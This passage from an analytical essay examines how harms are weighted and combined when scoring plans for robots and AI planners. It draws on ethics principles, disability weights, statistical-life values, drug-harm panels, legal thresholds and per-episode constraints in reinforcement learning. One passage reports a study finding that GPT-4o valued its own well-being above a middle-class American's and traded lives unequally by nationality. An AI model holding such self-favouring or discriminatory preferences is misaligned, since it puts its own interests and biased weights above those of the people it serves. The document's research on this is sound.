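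Including a fixed baseline in an additive score often does not affect the ranking of plans. If every plan's total includes the same 10 for an old fracture, subtracting 10 from each leaves the plans in the same order. The same is true of any other fixed baseline, including the harm that would happen if the planner did nothing. The baseline can affect the ranking only if the designer does not let harms prevented offset harms caused.

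Suppose a shelf is about to fall and break Ann's wrist. The robot can do nothing, push Ann clear and bruise her, or prop up the shelf in a way that bruises Ben. The last column of the table counts only how much worse off each person ends up than if the robot had done nothing.

| Plan | Total harm | Total minus baseline | Harm caused, person by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignore the shelf | 10 | 0 | 0 |
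| push Ann clear, bruising her | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| prop up the shelf, bruising Ben | 1 | −9 | 1 |

If we count the harm that happens, either rescue is better than letting the shelf hit Ann. If we count only the harm the robot causes, pushing Ann clear and letting the shelf hit her rank equally, and the rescue that bruises Ben is the worst option. The final column is consistent with the idea that a benefit to Ann can't compensate Ben, but it gives the robot no reason to help anyone. A designer could use the total to break ties in the final column. The robot would then push Ann clear, but if that were impossible, it would still let her break her wrist to avoid bruising Ben.

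### Choosing a baseline

Deciding what a plan causes requires a view of what would have happened otherwise. Lindner and colleagues compare a plan with versions in which the planner skips some of the actions. Under their do-no-harm principle, a plan is permissible if every harm in its final state would remain whichever actions the planner skipped. They also define a stricter "Asimovian" principle, named after Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must neither harm people nor allow harm through inaction. It forbids a plan if any other plan would have avoided one of its harms.

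The principle has to cover skipping actions in combination. Suppose a robot opens two gas taps, either of which is enough to poison everyone in the room. Skipping only one action still leaves everyone poisoned, so neither action seems to cause the harm, but skipping both prevents it.

Harm can also be measured against the situation at the start. Lindner and colleagues report that a do-no-harm rule proposed by Weld and Etzioni in 1994 accepts a harm in the final state if it was already present in the initial state. Under that rule, a robot could set Ann's broken wrist and then break it again. Comparing this plan with one that omits only the second break reveals the harm. But Lindner and colleagues' own principle permits a robot to injure someone if the injury heals by the end, unless the modeller adds harm facts.

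Skipping actions also gives a doubtful result when something else would have caused the same harm. If the robot breaks Ann's wrist just before the shelf would have, she has a broken wrist either way, so the robot hasn't violated the do-no-harm principle. Many people would say the robot broke her wrist and should answer for it. A score based on the harm that happens is also the same in both cases, but it isn't meant to measure what the robot caused.

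Lindner and colleagues apply six principles to the diverted trolley and to a variant in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path.

| Principle | Requirement | Diverting the trolley | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | no action is bad in itself | permissible | impermissible |
| Utilitarian | no reachable final state has a higher total | permissible | permissible |
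| Do no harm | skipping actions would not remove any final harm | impermissible | impermissible |
| Asimovian | no other plan would avoid any final harm | impermissible | impermissible |
| No instrumental harm | no harm is a means to the goal | permissible | impermissible |
| Double effect | no bad action, no harmful means, a good aim, no bad aim and a positive total | permissible | impermissible |

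The Asimovian principle also forbids doing nothing, since the five deaths were avoidable, so it leaves the bystander with no permissible plan. A total can't distinguish the two cases, because each plan saves five people and kills one. The cases differ in whether the death is a means of saving the five. To test this, Lindner and colleagues delete the death from the effects of the plan's actions and check whether the plan still reaches its goal. Diverting the trolley saves the five even if nobody is on the side track, but in the footbridge case only the man's body stops the trolley.

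This information is about the plan as a whole, so a designer can't supply it by attaching a weight to the statement "someone has died". A practical approach is to use such principles to exclude plans and a damage score to rank the rest, but the checks can be slow. Checking whether any action is bad in itself takes only one pass through the plan. The do-no-harm, instrumental-harm and double-effect checks are co-NP-complete, and the number of combinations a direct search would have to consider doubles with each additional action. The utilitarian and Asimovian checks are PSPACE-complete because they also have to consider every other plan the agent could have followed.

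### When other agents contribute

Causation becomes still harder to assign when several agents act at once. Grandi and colleagues consider agents that don't know one another's plans and define two kinds of blameworthiness. An agent is passively blameworthy for a violated value if, given what the others do, it could have prevented the violation. It is actively blameworthy if its plan violates the value whatever the others do, although the value could have been satisfied. An agent can apply both definitions before it acts.

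In one of their examples, several agents want someone to empty a bin. An agent that judges each plan by its best possible outcome can't decide between emptying the bin and doing nothing, because another agent might empty it anyway. Majer and Sedlár's ⊕, which keeps the best run when outcomes are uncertain, has the same weakness. Blameworthiness gives the agent a reason to empty the bin, because if it does nothing and the bin stays full, it will be passively blameworthy.

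In another example, a robot looks after two children and their toys. One of its values is that nobody should take a toy from anyone else. Judging each plan by its worst outcome doesn't help the robot, because the children might break the rule whatever it does. But the robot is both actively and passively blameworthy if it takes a toy, and neither if it doesn't, even if one child then takes a toy from the other. A score that counted every stolen toy would also count the child's theft against the robot.

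These definitions identify the values for which an agent would be to blame, but not how much blame it deserves. Grandi and colleagues say that a model by Alechina and colleagues can assign degrees of responsibility, though only for problems with a single goal and without a link to ethics. They don't define a ranking of plans by blame, and they prove that determining either kind of blameworthiness is PSPACE-complete. A designer could still assign a penalty of 10 to a fracture that the robot's plan guarantees and 5 to one it merely fails to prevent. The robot would then bear some responsibility for what others do, but less than for harm its own plan guarantees. The two-to-one ratio would be a further moral judgment, separate from the weight given to the fracture itself.

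## Where the weights come from

A designer who needs a number for a fracture can use an existing one. Health researchers, transport regulators and expert panels have published weights for harms, and legislators have put thresholds for deaths and property damage into law. Since 2025, researchers have also inferred exchange rates between harms from the choices of language models. All these numbers depend on who compared the harms and what question they were answering, and a different question can change a weight severalfold.

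### Asking who is healthier

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world's population loses to each disease and injury. Its disability weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. A year in a state with a weight of 0.2 counts as a fifth of a year lost, and the study adds these losses to the years lost to early death.

Panels of health professionals set the weights for the first edition, which covered 1990, by answering two kinds of person trade-off question. In the first, they estimated how many people with a condition, such as blindness, would have to be restored to health for a year to do as much good as giving 1,000 healthy people an extra year of life. An answer of 5,000 gives the condition a weight of 1,000/5,000 = 0.2. In the second, they estimated how many people with the condition would have to be given an extra year of life to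 do the same amount of good. An answer of N gives a weight of 1 − 1,000/N, so a panel member who answered 5,000 to the first question had to answer 1,250 to the second to be consistent. Panel members whose answers were inconsistent had to revise them.

Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord objected in 1999 that such questions make people value disabled lives less. A panel member who thought a blind person's extra year was worth as much as anyone else's had to answer 1,000 to the second question, which gave blindness a weight of 0. Panel members therefore could not express the common view that blindness is a serious loss and that blind people's lives count equally.

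The 2010 edition based its weights on surveys of the public instead. According to *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year*, 14,710 people took part in surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 answered online. They read lay descriptions of two health states chosen at random from 220 and decided which was healthier.

Nobody in these comparisons gives a number, so researchers have to infer the distances between states from how often people disagree. Two studies that repeated the method, *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* in four European countries and *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, used a technique called probit regression. In its simplest form, it places each state at a point s on a line of severity and assumes that people's impressions scatter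 around that point in a bell curve. Then

share of people who call A healthier than B = Φ(s_B − s_A),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people split evenly, the distance is 0. If 84% call A healthier, B is one unit worse, and if 98% do, B is about two units worse.

The model treats disagreement as noise around a shared scale. If half the public is sure that deafness is worse than chronic pain and the other half is sure of the reverse, the model puts the two states at the same point. It would do the same if everyone found them equally bad, or if everyone thought they couldn't be ranked and picked at random. The surveys therefore can't test whether health states share a scale.

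The line also has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers need a second kind of question to set them. They ask which of two programmes does more for the population's health, one that saves some number of lives or one that prevents a larger number of non-fatal illnesses. If people split evenly between saving 1,000 lives and preventing 5,000 cases of lifelong illness, the illness gets a weight of about 0.2. With several weights set this way, the researchers can convert every position on the line into a number between 0 and 1.

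The Japanese study, which had 37,318 respondents, gives an untreated spinal cord injury at neck level a weight of 0.707 and mild anaemia a weight of 0.004. A planner that adds these weights would treat 177 people with mild anaemia as equal to one person with the spinal injury for the same length of time. But the uncertainty intervals run from 0.527 to 0.842 for the injury and from 0.001 to 0.009 for anaemia. If we take opposite ends of the two intervals, which exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, the number of people with anaemia could be from 59 to 842.

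Weights also differ between places. Of 226 states that the Japanese researchers could compare with the 2013 global set, 55 had weights that differed by more than a factor of two, although the two sets correlated strongly overall. For *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) ran a survey in a poor part of Cape Town because they doubted that universal weights represent what such communities prefer. Some of the variation comes from method. *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) describes alternative sets of weights that differ in who answered, how they learned about each state and how they valued it. The anchoring step seems especially weak. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* took its anchors from the 2013 global study because earlier work had found web answers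 to the questions about programmes to be of low quality. Its weights therefore reflect Dutch opinion about which illnesses are worse, but not about how illness compares with death.

In the 2021 edition, the weights come from surveys in nine countries and the internet survey, with descriptions of at most 35 words. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* reports that the study applies the same weights to every age, sex and place. When one person has two conditions, the researchers multiply instead of adding. The usual formula is

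a ⊗ b = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b),

which combines 0.2 and 0.3 into 0.44. This works in a semiring in which ⊕ takes the minimum, and it makes death an absolute weight, because 1 ⊗ b = 1 for any b. But it applies only within one person. Losses to different people still add up, so a planner with disability weights has to keep a record for each person and add the records at the end. And because the weights are per year, a broken wrist that heals in six weeks counts for little.

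Critics from the disability movement object that these weights treat a disability as a fixed quantity of loss. How much blindness limits someone's life depends on things like whether the local buses announce their stops, and people who live with a disability often rate their lives more highly than outsiders expect. The study defends its weights as measures of lost health, not of welfare or a person's worth. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the weights less useful for scoring harm. The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 in the first edition to about 0.2 in 2010, probably in part because many people consider a blind person fairly healthy. A planner that used the 2010 weight instead of the earlier one would accept three times as many cases of blindness to avoid the same number of deaths, though nobody had concluded that losing one's sight is only a third as bad as previously thought.

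### Prices for small risks

Prices put deaths, injuries and damaged property on one scale. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) points to private decisions in which people take the risk of injury and death into account, such as choosing a job or buying a product. Suppose workers in one job run an extra yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 and earn $1,420 more a year than comparable workers elsewhere. Together, 10,000 of them accept one extra expected death a year in return for $14.2 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life.

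The official value of a statistical life in US transport policy is currently $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes. The Department of Transportation (2011) published fractions of this value for six grades of injury, and the US regulator of trucks and buses still uses them in its *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025).

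| Grade of injury | Fraction of a statistical life | Value at $14.2 million | Injuries equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 333 |
| moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | 21 |
| serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million | 9.5 |
| severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million | 3.8 |
| critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million | 1.7 |
| unsurvivable | 1 | $14.2 million | 1 |

A bruise is normally a minor injury on this scale and a simple broken wrist a moderate one, so the fracture would weigh about 16 times as much as the bruise. The scale also covers damaged vehicles and traffic jams. FMCSA puts the average cost of a truck or bus crash, in 2023 dollars, at $15.2 million if someone dies, $330,946 if someone is injured and $49,261 if nobody is hurt. One fatal crash therefore counts as much as 309 crashes that only damage property and hold up traffic.

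Only the top value in the table comes from what people pay or accept. The fractions below it come from estimates of lost quality-adjusted life years, which rely on judgments about health states much as disability weights do. Rough agreement between the fractions and disability weights therefore gives a designer less support for either than agreement between independent sources would.

The top value reflects the money people accept for taking very small risks, often with little choice of job and poor information about the danger, but a planner may impose much larger risks on people who have not agreed to them. Poorer people also accept less money for the same risk. The Department of Transportation avoids valuing their lives less by using one national average, which is an ethical decision rather than a result taken from market data. Regulators have not always valued all ages equally. According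 to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that counted a child's life at twice an adult's, and returned to a single value on February 24, 2026.

### When a harm has no price

In January 2026, newspapers reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had stopped counting the health benefits of cleaner air. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) quotes a New York Times headline that said the agency had valued human life at "Zero Dollars".

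The agency's own documents describe a narrower change. It came with a rule on gas turbines, EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), which took effect on January 15. The agency writes in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) that it will not convert the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone into dollars until it trusts its models enough to resume, but will keep quantifying emissions in the meantime. It argues that earlier analyses gave the public a false sense of precision, particularly by using an average benefit per ton that doesn't account for where the pollution goes. "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering", an EPA spokeswoman told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026).

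So the agency did not set the value of a life at zero. But the same analysis still gives the industry's side in dollars, as net savings of $33.8 million to $87.0 million from 2025 to 2032 at a 3% discount rate. The agency acknowledges that some efficient new turbines will emit more nitrogen oxides, which harm health, but puts no dollar figure on the harm. Leaving a term out of a sum has the same effect as entering 0, so anyone who compares options by the dollar total gives the resulting illnesses and deaths no weight. The law professor Richard Revesz objects in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits without a dollar amount are easier to ignore. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method for valuing health risks, told Carrier Management (2026) that using a value of zero for expected lives saved was unprecedented.

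The practical effect depends on whether officials use the total to decide. Mondaq points out that the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set turbine standards by comparing the available technologies, and that EPA did not weigh costs against health benefits in this rule or in the earlier proposal. Other rules have more at stake. The Los Angeles Times reports that, under the previous administration, EPA estimated that a proposed rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent. That number may well be too precise. Still, a wide range would express the uncertainty better than giving no number, which readers will tend to treat as zero.

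### Expert panels and swing weights

Neither disability weights nor injury prices cover harms such as a broken family or a rise in crime, but a panel of experts can score any harm its members can discuss. In 2010 David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips published the best-known example of this method, a ranking of 20 drugs by the harm they do in the UK. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* lists the ranking's 16 criteria, which include deaths, dependence, loss of relationships, crime, family adversities and environmental damage.

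For each criterion, the panel first gave 100 points to the most harmful drug and placed the others between 0 and 100. The scores can't yet be compared across criteria, since 100 for environmental damage may be far less serious than 100 for deaths. The panel therefore used swing weighting, in which members judged how much the change from 0 to 100 on one criterion mattered compared with the same change on another. They then scaled the weights to add up to 100% and calculated a weighted sum for every drug.

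Swing weights depend on the range of harms under comparison. Suppose the available plans cause at most one fracture and at most six bruises. If a panel judges the swing from none to six bruises to be 60% as bad as the swing from none to one fracture, a bruise weighs a tenth as much as a fracture. If the planner later moves to a building where a plan could cause 60 bruises, and the designer keeps the 60%, a bruise will weigh only a hundredth as much as a fracture. The panel therefore has to redo the comparison whenever the range changes. People who answer a general question like "How important are bruises compared with fractures?" usually have no range in mind, so their answers can't serve as weights.

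Alcohol came first in the UK ranking with 72 points, ahead of heroin and crack cocaine. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, attacked both the calculation and its purpose. They note that the overall score is

0.46 × harm to users + 0.54 × harm to others,

and argue that the first part measures harm per user while the second mostly measures harm to society as a whole. Tobacco scored 26 and the sedative GHB 19. The UK had 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users, so few people would believe that tobacco does only a third more harm. The scores come out so close because the panel gave both drugs 37 for harm to users, and tobacco's much greater use affected only the other part.

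They also object to adding the criteria together. A sum requires preferential independence, which drug dependence violates. People can't stop taking water, but it does no harm, and arsenic is deadly, but nobody wants to take it. Neither is much of a problem, but a deadly drug that people can't stop taking is. No set of weights in a sum can represent this, though a score that multiplied dependence by harm could.

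Even a good formula would need weights, and Caulkins and colleagues think expertise cannot settle what they should be. The panel gave deaths directly from a drug, such as overdoses, 80% of the weight it gave deaths related to the drug in other ways. Pharmacologists know more than others about how many deaths of each kind occur, but nothing in pharmacology supports the 80%. Caulkins and colleagues would leave the weighing to policymakers and give them a table with a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one for its present legal status and one for a different status.

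Nutt replied that a ranking can be useful without being perfect. He added in Medical Xpress (2011) that politicians who classify a drug already reduce its harms to a single point on a scale. This is a fair answer to the complaint about using one number, because politicians given a table of separate harms would still have to decide how to classify the drug. It doesn't answer the complaint about tobacco and GHB, which is about what the number measures.

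Broman et al. (2026) report that a European panel in 2015 also ranked alcohol, heroin and crack as the three most harmful drugs, in that order, and that panels in Australia and New Zealand ranked alcohol and methamphetamine highest. Their own panel of 17 experts, which met in Ohio in July 2024 and scored 19 drugs on 18 criteria, instead ranked fentanyl first with 90, followed by methamphetamine (84), crack (83) and heroin (82). Cannabis got 32 and mushrooms 3. The facilitator considered differences of up to 5 points on a criterion too small to affect the overall results, so the order of methamphetamine, crack and heroin means very little.

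The US panel defined harm to users as covering both the harm to each person and the number of people harmed. Some members wanted two separate criteria, but the facilitator, Phillips, explained that earlier panels had considered both together. The UK panel seems to have given little weight to the number of people harmed, since it scored tobacco and GHB equally.

The US panel also added "legal consequences" as a harm, and Ohio State University's *US Drug Policy Does Not Align with Experts' Rankings of Drug Harms* (2026) reports that it ranked relatively high. A drug can therefore gain points because it is illegal, which makes its score hard to use as evidence about whether it should be illegal. The ranking's correlation with the drugs' legal classification was still −0.26, even though counting legal consequences should make the two agree better. That figure depends partly on how the researchers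 coded the law, giving 5 points to the strictest category, 4 to the next and 0 to legal drugs such as alcohol.

*Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* compares five earlier rankings and notes that one senior researcher took part in all of them, so the agreement between the earlier panels is weaker evidence than it looks. Other groups rank drugs somewhat differently. In *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics*, 101 German addiction specialists produced a ranking that correlated at 0.73 with the European one, but they judged alcohol, nicotine and cannabis less harmful, and mushrooms more harmful, than the European panel did. *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments* finds that drug users tend to place alcohol just below the traditional illegal drugs, whereas most expert studies place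 it first. The choice of panel members clearly affects the weights, and in the US study the five lead researchers chose the invitees, partly from their own networks.

### Thresholds in law

A designer who distrusts experts may prefer numbers that an elected legislature has approved. Two recent American laws on advanced AI systems pair a casualty threshold with a property damage threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", defined as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident, of certain kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature passed it in 2025 with thresholds of 100 people or $1 billion, and amendments in 2026 matched its definition to California's.

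Because "or" joins the two thresholds, dividing $1 billion by 50 doesn't show that California values a casualty at $20 million. The same reasoning would imply that New York doubled its value of a casualty, from $10 million to $20 million, when it amended the bill. Similarly, an airline may charge extra for a bag that weighs more than 23 kilograms or measures more than 158 centimetres in total, but this doesn't mean it treats a kilogram as equivalent to about 7 centimetres. Each limit marks a point at which the airline starts to object, and the two points need not be equally bad.

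The law's treatment of mixed cases makes the difference clear. Let n be the number of people killed or seriously injured and d the property damage in billions of dollars. An incident passes the threshold if

max(n/50, d) > 1.

An incident with 45 casualties and $900 million in damage scores 0.9, which is below the statute's threshold. Under a rule that counted each casualty as $20 million and added the two harms, the same incident would score 1.8 and be included. The statute contains no such rule, and legislators who think a life is worth $1 million, is worth $100 million or can't be priced could all have voted for the statute. The statute also doesn't rank incidents on the same side of the threshold, so it can't be used to determine whether 60 casualties are worse than $2 billion in damage.

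The definition does imply one ratio in its count of people, where a serious injury counts as much as a death. On the transport scale, a "serious" injury counts for about a tenth of a death. Equal weighting is sensible for a law that only has to decide which risks developers must address, but a damage score that used it would rate a plan that kills 51 people as less harmful than one that seriously injures 52.

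### Exchange rates from language models

A language model can compare thousands of pairs of harms in an afternoon, which makes it a tempting source of weights. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, shows how to derive exchange rates between outcomes from a model's answers. The researchers had models choose one outcome from each pair, and presented each pair in both orders to correct for a tendency to pick the first option. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, using a statistical model of noisy choice much like the one used to derive disability weights.

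To compare goods in different quantities, they fitted a curve to each good X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

Setting the utility curves for two goods equal gives the amount of one that a language model would trade for the other. "Utility Engineering" reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

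Converting forced choices into exchange rates between lives magnifies small differences. If both curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp((b₂ − b₁)/a). Suppose the slope is 0.3 and the gap between the curves is 0.69. In the model of noisy choice described earlier, that gap means that GPT-4o would pick one nationality over the other about 75% of the time for equal numbers of people. The exchange rate is then exp(2.3), or about 10 to 1. If a change in wording reduced the 75% to 60%, the rate would fall to about 2.3 to 1.

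Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they measured stayed similar when they varied the prompts. But in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested survey-style measurements of what language models prefer and found that the results were highly unstable across formats, and that minor changes in method could alter the conclusions. The two findings are compatible, because utilities for hundreds of very different outcomes can correlate well across prompts even when the small gaps between nationalities shift.

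In a forced choice, a model that treats all lives as equal still has to pick one option, so any slight bias in its picks will look like a preference. Letting it answer "equally bad" would better test whether it has an exchange rate at all.

The logarithm also makes these rates unsuitable as weights in a sum. On such a curve, going from 1 death to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If the curves for two harms have different slopes, the exchange rate changes with the numbers involved. Even a stable rate would only describe the model's choices, and there is no reason to treat those choices as correct. It would mainly be useful for checking a planner that relies on a language model, because the planner may be applying weights its designer never approved.

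### Refusing to trade

Many people refuse to answer such questions, though language models answer them when researchers force them to. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied this refusal in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). They distinguish taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value such as a child's life against money or convenience, from tragic trade-offs, which set one sacred value against another.

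In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant or save the hospital $1 million. In another version, he had to choose which of two boys would get a transplant. The researchers also varied what he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. Participants thought better of him for taking his time when he was choosing between two children, but worse of him for taking his time when he was choosing between a child and money, even if he ended up saving the boy.

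These participants thought the choice between the boy and the money was so obvious that a decent person wouldn't need to think about it. That fits lexical priority, or Chang's emphatic comparability, much better than the view that the two are unranked. If the boy and the money were unranked, long thought would be appropriate, and there would be no reason to condemn someone who chose the money. Raz might say that the administrator's hesitation shows he doesn't understand what a child's life is, which would explain the condemnation without any ranking. But Raz also denies that taking the money is a mistake about value, and the participants seem to have thought it was.

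A refusal also doesn't show that someone would hold to the priority in every choice. A million dollars can pay for other patients' treatment, and Tetlock found that people's opposition softens when a taboo trade-off between money and a life is reframed as a tragic one between lives. Many people who would condemn the administrator also vote for health budgets that leave some treatments unfunded, usually without seeing the patients who go untreated. Their votes imply limits on what they would spend to save a life, although they might refuse to state a limit.

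A designer therefore can't simply record a refusal such as "no amount of money is enough" as an infinite weight. Dropping the people who refuse would be no better, because it would leave only the weights of those most willing to trade. A survey could instead offer separate answers for "the first harm is always worse", "neither is worse, and they are not equally bad" and "I object to being asked". The first answer supports placing that harm in a higher tier, and the second supports keeping separate totals for the two harms. People who choose the third may still have a ranking, which the researcher could look for in choices they already make, such as how they vote on a hospital's budget.

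## How the best plan changes with the weights and the semiring

Published weights for the same harm can differ by a factor of two or more, and people who agree on the weights may still disagree about how to combine them. A designer needs to resolve these disagreements only if they change which plan is best. With three plans, it is easy to work out exactly when that happens.

### The three plans under each rule

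Let a bruise keep its weight of 1, and let a fracture weigh f and a disclosure d. The totals are then f for P1, 6 for P2 and 3d for P3, so the sum selects

- P1 if f is below both 6 and 3d
- P2 if f is above 6 and d is above 2
- P3 if d is below 2 and 3d is below f

On the boundaries, plans tie. The table gives the choice under each rule for the original weights and for two alternatives.

| Rule | f = 10, d = 3 | f = 5, d = 3 | f = 10, d = 1.5 |
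|---|---|---|---|
| sum of all harms | P2 | P1 | P3 |
| fracture absolute or alone in the top tier, the rest added | P2 | P2 | P3 |
| worst single harm | P2 | P2 | P2 |
| tiers: fracture, disclosure, bruise | P2 | P2 | P2 |
| tiers: fracture, bruise, disclosure | P3 | P3 | P3 |
| one total for injuries, another for disclosures | P2 and P3 | P1 and P3 | P2 and P3 |
| a separate total for each kind of harm | all three | all three | all three |

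In the middle column, the sum selects P1 because six bruises together weigh more than a fracture. With the same weights, the worst-harm rule selects P2 because nobody in P2 suffers more than a bruise. It would stop selecting P2 only if a fracture or a disclosure weighed less than a bruise. Two designers who disagree about which rule to use can't settle the matter by measuring fractures more carefully, because they disagree about whether harms to different people add up.

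Since each plan causes only one kind of harm, the best plan under strict tiers is the one whose harm is in the lowest tier, whatever the weights. A designer who put fractures in the lowest tier would get P1.

P2 ranks first under more of the rules in this table than any other plan, but that is weak evidence in its favour because several of the rules are similar. Adding another variant of tiers would change the count without giving any new reason to choose a plan.

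Switching semirings sometimes changes only the notation. Batz and colleagues list the Viterbi semiring, which multiplies numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the largest product. If a designer replaces each weight w with ½ʷ, the three plans score ½¹⁰, ½⁶ and ½⁹. P2 has the largest score, and the ranking always matches the one from the tropical semiring. They also list the "arctic" semiring, which adds the weights along a run and keeps the largest total. It gives 10 for the three plans, which is the most damage the program could do if something other than the planner chose the plan. A designer who doesn't know how the open choices will turn out can report both a best case of 6 and a worst case of 10.

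### Plans that no weights select

Each of the three plans is best under some weights. This is not true of every plan worth considering. Suppose there are two kinds of harm and three plans, with totals (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6). None dominates another. Let the two kinds of harm have positive weights u and v. The scores are

10u, 10v and 6u + 6v.

If (6, 6) had the lowest score, 6u + 6v would be at most 10u and also at most 10v. Adding these conditions gives 12(u + v) ≤ 10(u + v), which is impossible when u and v are positive, so no such weights give (6, 6) the lowest score, even in a tie.

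A weighted sum never selects (6, 6) because that plan lies on the higher-harm side of the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), which passes through (5, 5). A compromise of (4, 4) lies on the lower-harm side of that line, and the sum selects it whenever v is between ⅔ and 1.5 times u. In general, a weighted sum can select only plans on the lower-harm edge of the convex hull, the region enclosed by straight lines between plans.

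The gap also appears in the original example if a fourth plan causes three bruises and two disclosures, for a total of 3 + 2d. This plan beats P2 only if d is below 1.5 and beats P3 only if d is above 3, so no value of d gives it the lowest total. If it caused one disclosure instead of two, it would beat both for any d between 1.5 and 3.

Fixed weights also push a planner to extremes when it makes the same choice repeatedly. If it chooses ten times between one fracture, with weight f, and one bruise, with weight 1, a plan with k fractures has a total of 10 + k(f − 1). The plan with the lowest total is ten bruises when f is above 1 and ten fractures when f is below 1. A mixture can be optimal only when f is exactly 1, because every plan then has the same total.

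A designer who has tried every combination of weights hasn't considered every defensible plan, though this doesn't show that (6, 6) is the right one. If the two numbers are harms to Ann and Ben, (6, 6) avoids putting all the harm on one of them. If they are bodily injury and loss of privacy, the designer may think that large amounts of either are disproportionately bad. Minimizing the larger of the two totals selects (6, 6), since 6 is less than 10. So does minimizing the sum of their squares, since 36 + 36 = 72 is less than 100.

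These rules can't simply replace ⊕, because they violate the distributive law. Adding (0, 5) to both (10, 0) and (6, 6) gives (10, 5) and (6, 11), which reverses their order under the first rule. The planner therefore has to keep the undominated set until the end, as it does when ranking by worst harm and then total. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes undominated policies as those that are optimal for some hypothetical "scalarization function", which turns several scores into one. (6, 6) fits this description only if the function can be something other than a weighted sum.

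Tossing a fair coin between the other two plans gives an expected 5 of each harm, so a defender of weights might argue that nobody needs (6, 6). This is a good argument if the planner makes the choice many times and only long-run totals matter. In a single choice, though, the coin toss always results in 10 of one harm and none of the other, which is what the compromise was meant to avoid.

In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that scores that attach one number to each step of an agent's behaviour can't express most tasks with several objectives, most tasks that call for caution about risk, or most tasks that depend on what the agent could have done.

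One alternative is to score complete plans by several rules at once. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp did this in a planner for self-driving cars. For each road user, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm, which depends on factors such as speed. It then scores each candidate trajectory by a weighted combination that includes the total risk, how unequally the risk falls on people, and the worst harm.

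A simpler mixture shows how this can make a compromise the best plan. Suppose a plan's score is its total plus w times its larger component. Then (10, 0) scores 10 + 10w and (6, 6) scores 12 + 6w, so the compromise has the lower score if w is above 0.5. The designer no longer has to accept an extreme plan, but must justify a weight for each rule as well as for each harm.

### The average and the single run

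The dispute about the coin toss also arises for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent goes through many episodes, each a run from start to finish, and usually learns to get the best average result. Suppose one agent causes one bruise in each of ten episodes, and another causes none in nine episodes and ten in the last. Any fixed weight for bruises gives the two agents the same average. A rule that allows at most one bruise per episode would accept the first agent and reject the second.

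Let G be the list of totals from one episode, E the average over episodes, and u the function that turns the totals into a score. A designer can maximize u(E[G]), which averages first, or E[u(G)], which scores each episode first. When u is a weighted sum, the two are equal, so no choice of weights can make the choice of plan depend on how harm is spread over episodes.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tested how much this matters in the survival game Craftax. In one task, the agent could easily get food by killing harmless animals, but it could also farm. Without restrictions, it killed an animal in 95% of episodes. The paper compared several training methods, including a fixed weight for each killing, a weight that adjusts itself until the average number of killings meets a limit, and a rule that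 gives credit for the game score only while an episode stays within its budget of one killing.

| Training method | Mean game score | Episodes with more than one killing | Mean killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| budget for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| self-adjusting weight | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Singh and colleagues present these as agents with similar scores and conclude that the budget prevents the worst episodes without lowering the game score. But the agent with the fixed weight killed almost twice as often on average as the agent with the budget, so some of its bad episodes reflect a lenient weight. With a stricter weight, the mean for the worst tenth fell to 1.18, at a game score of 32.9.

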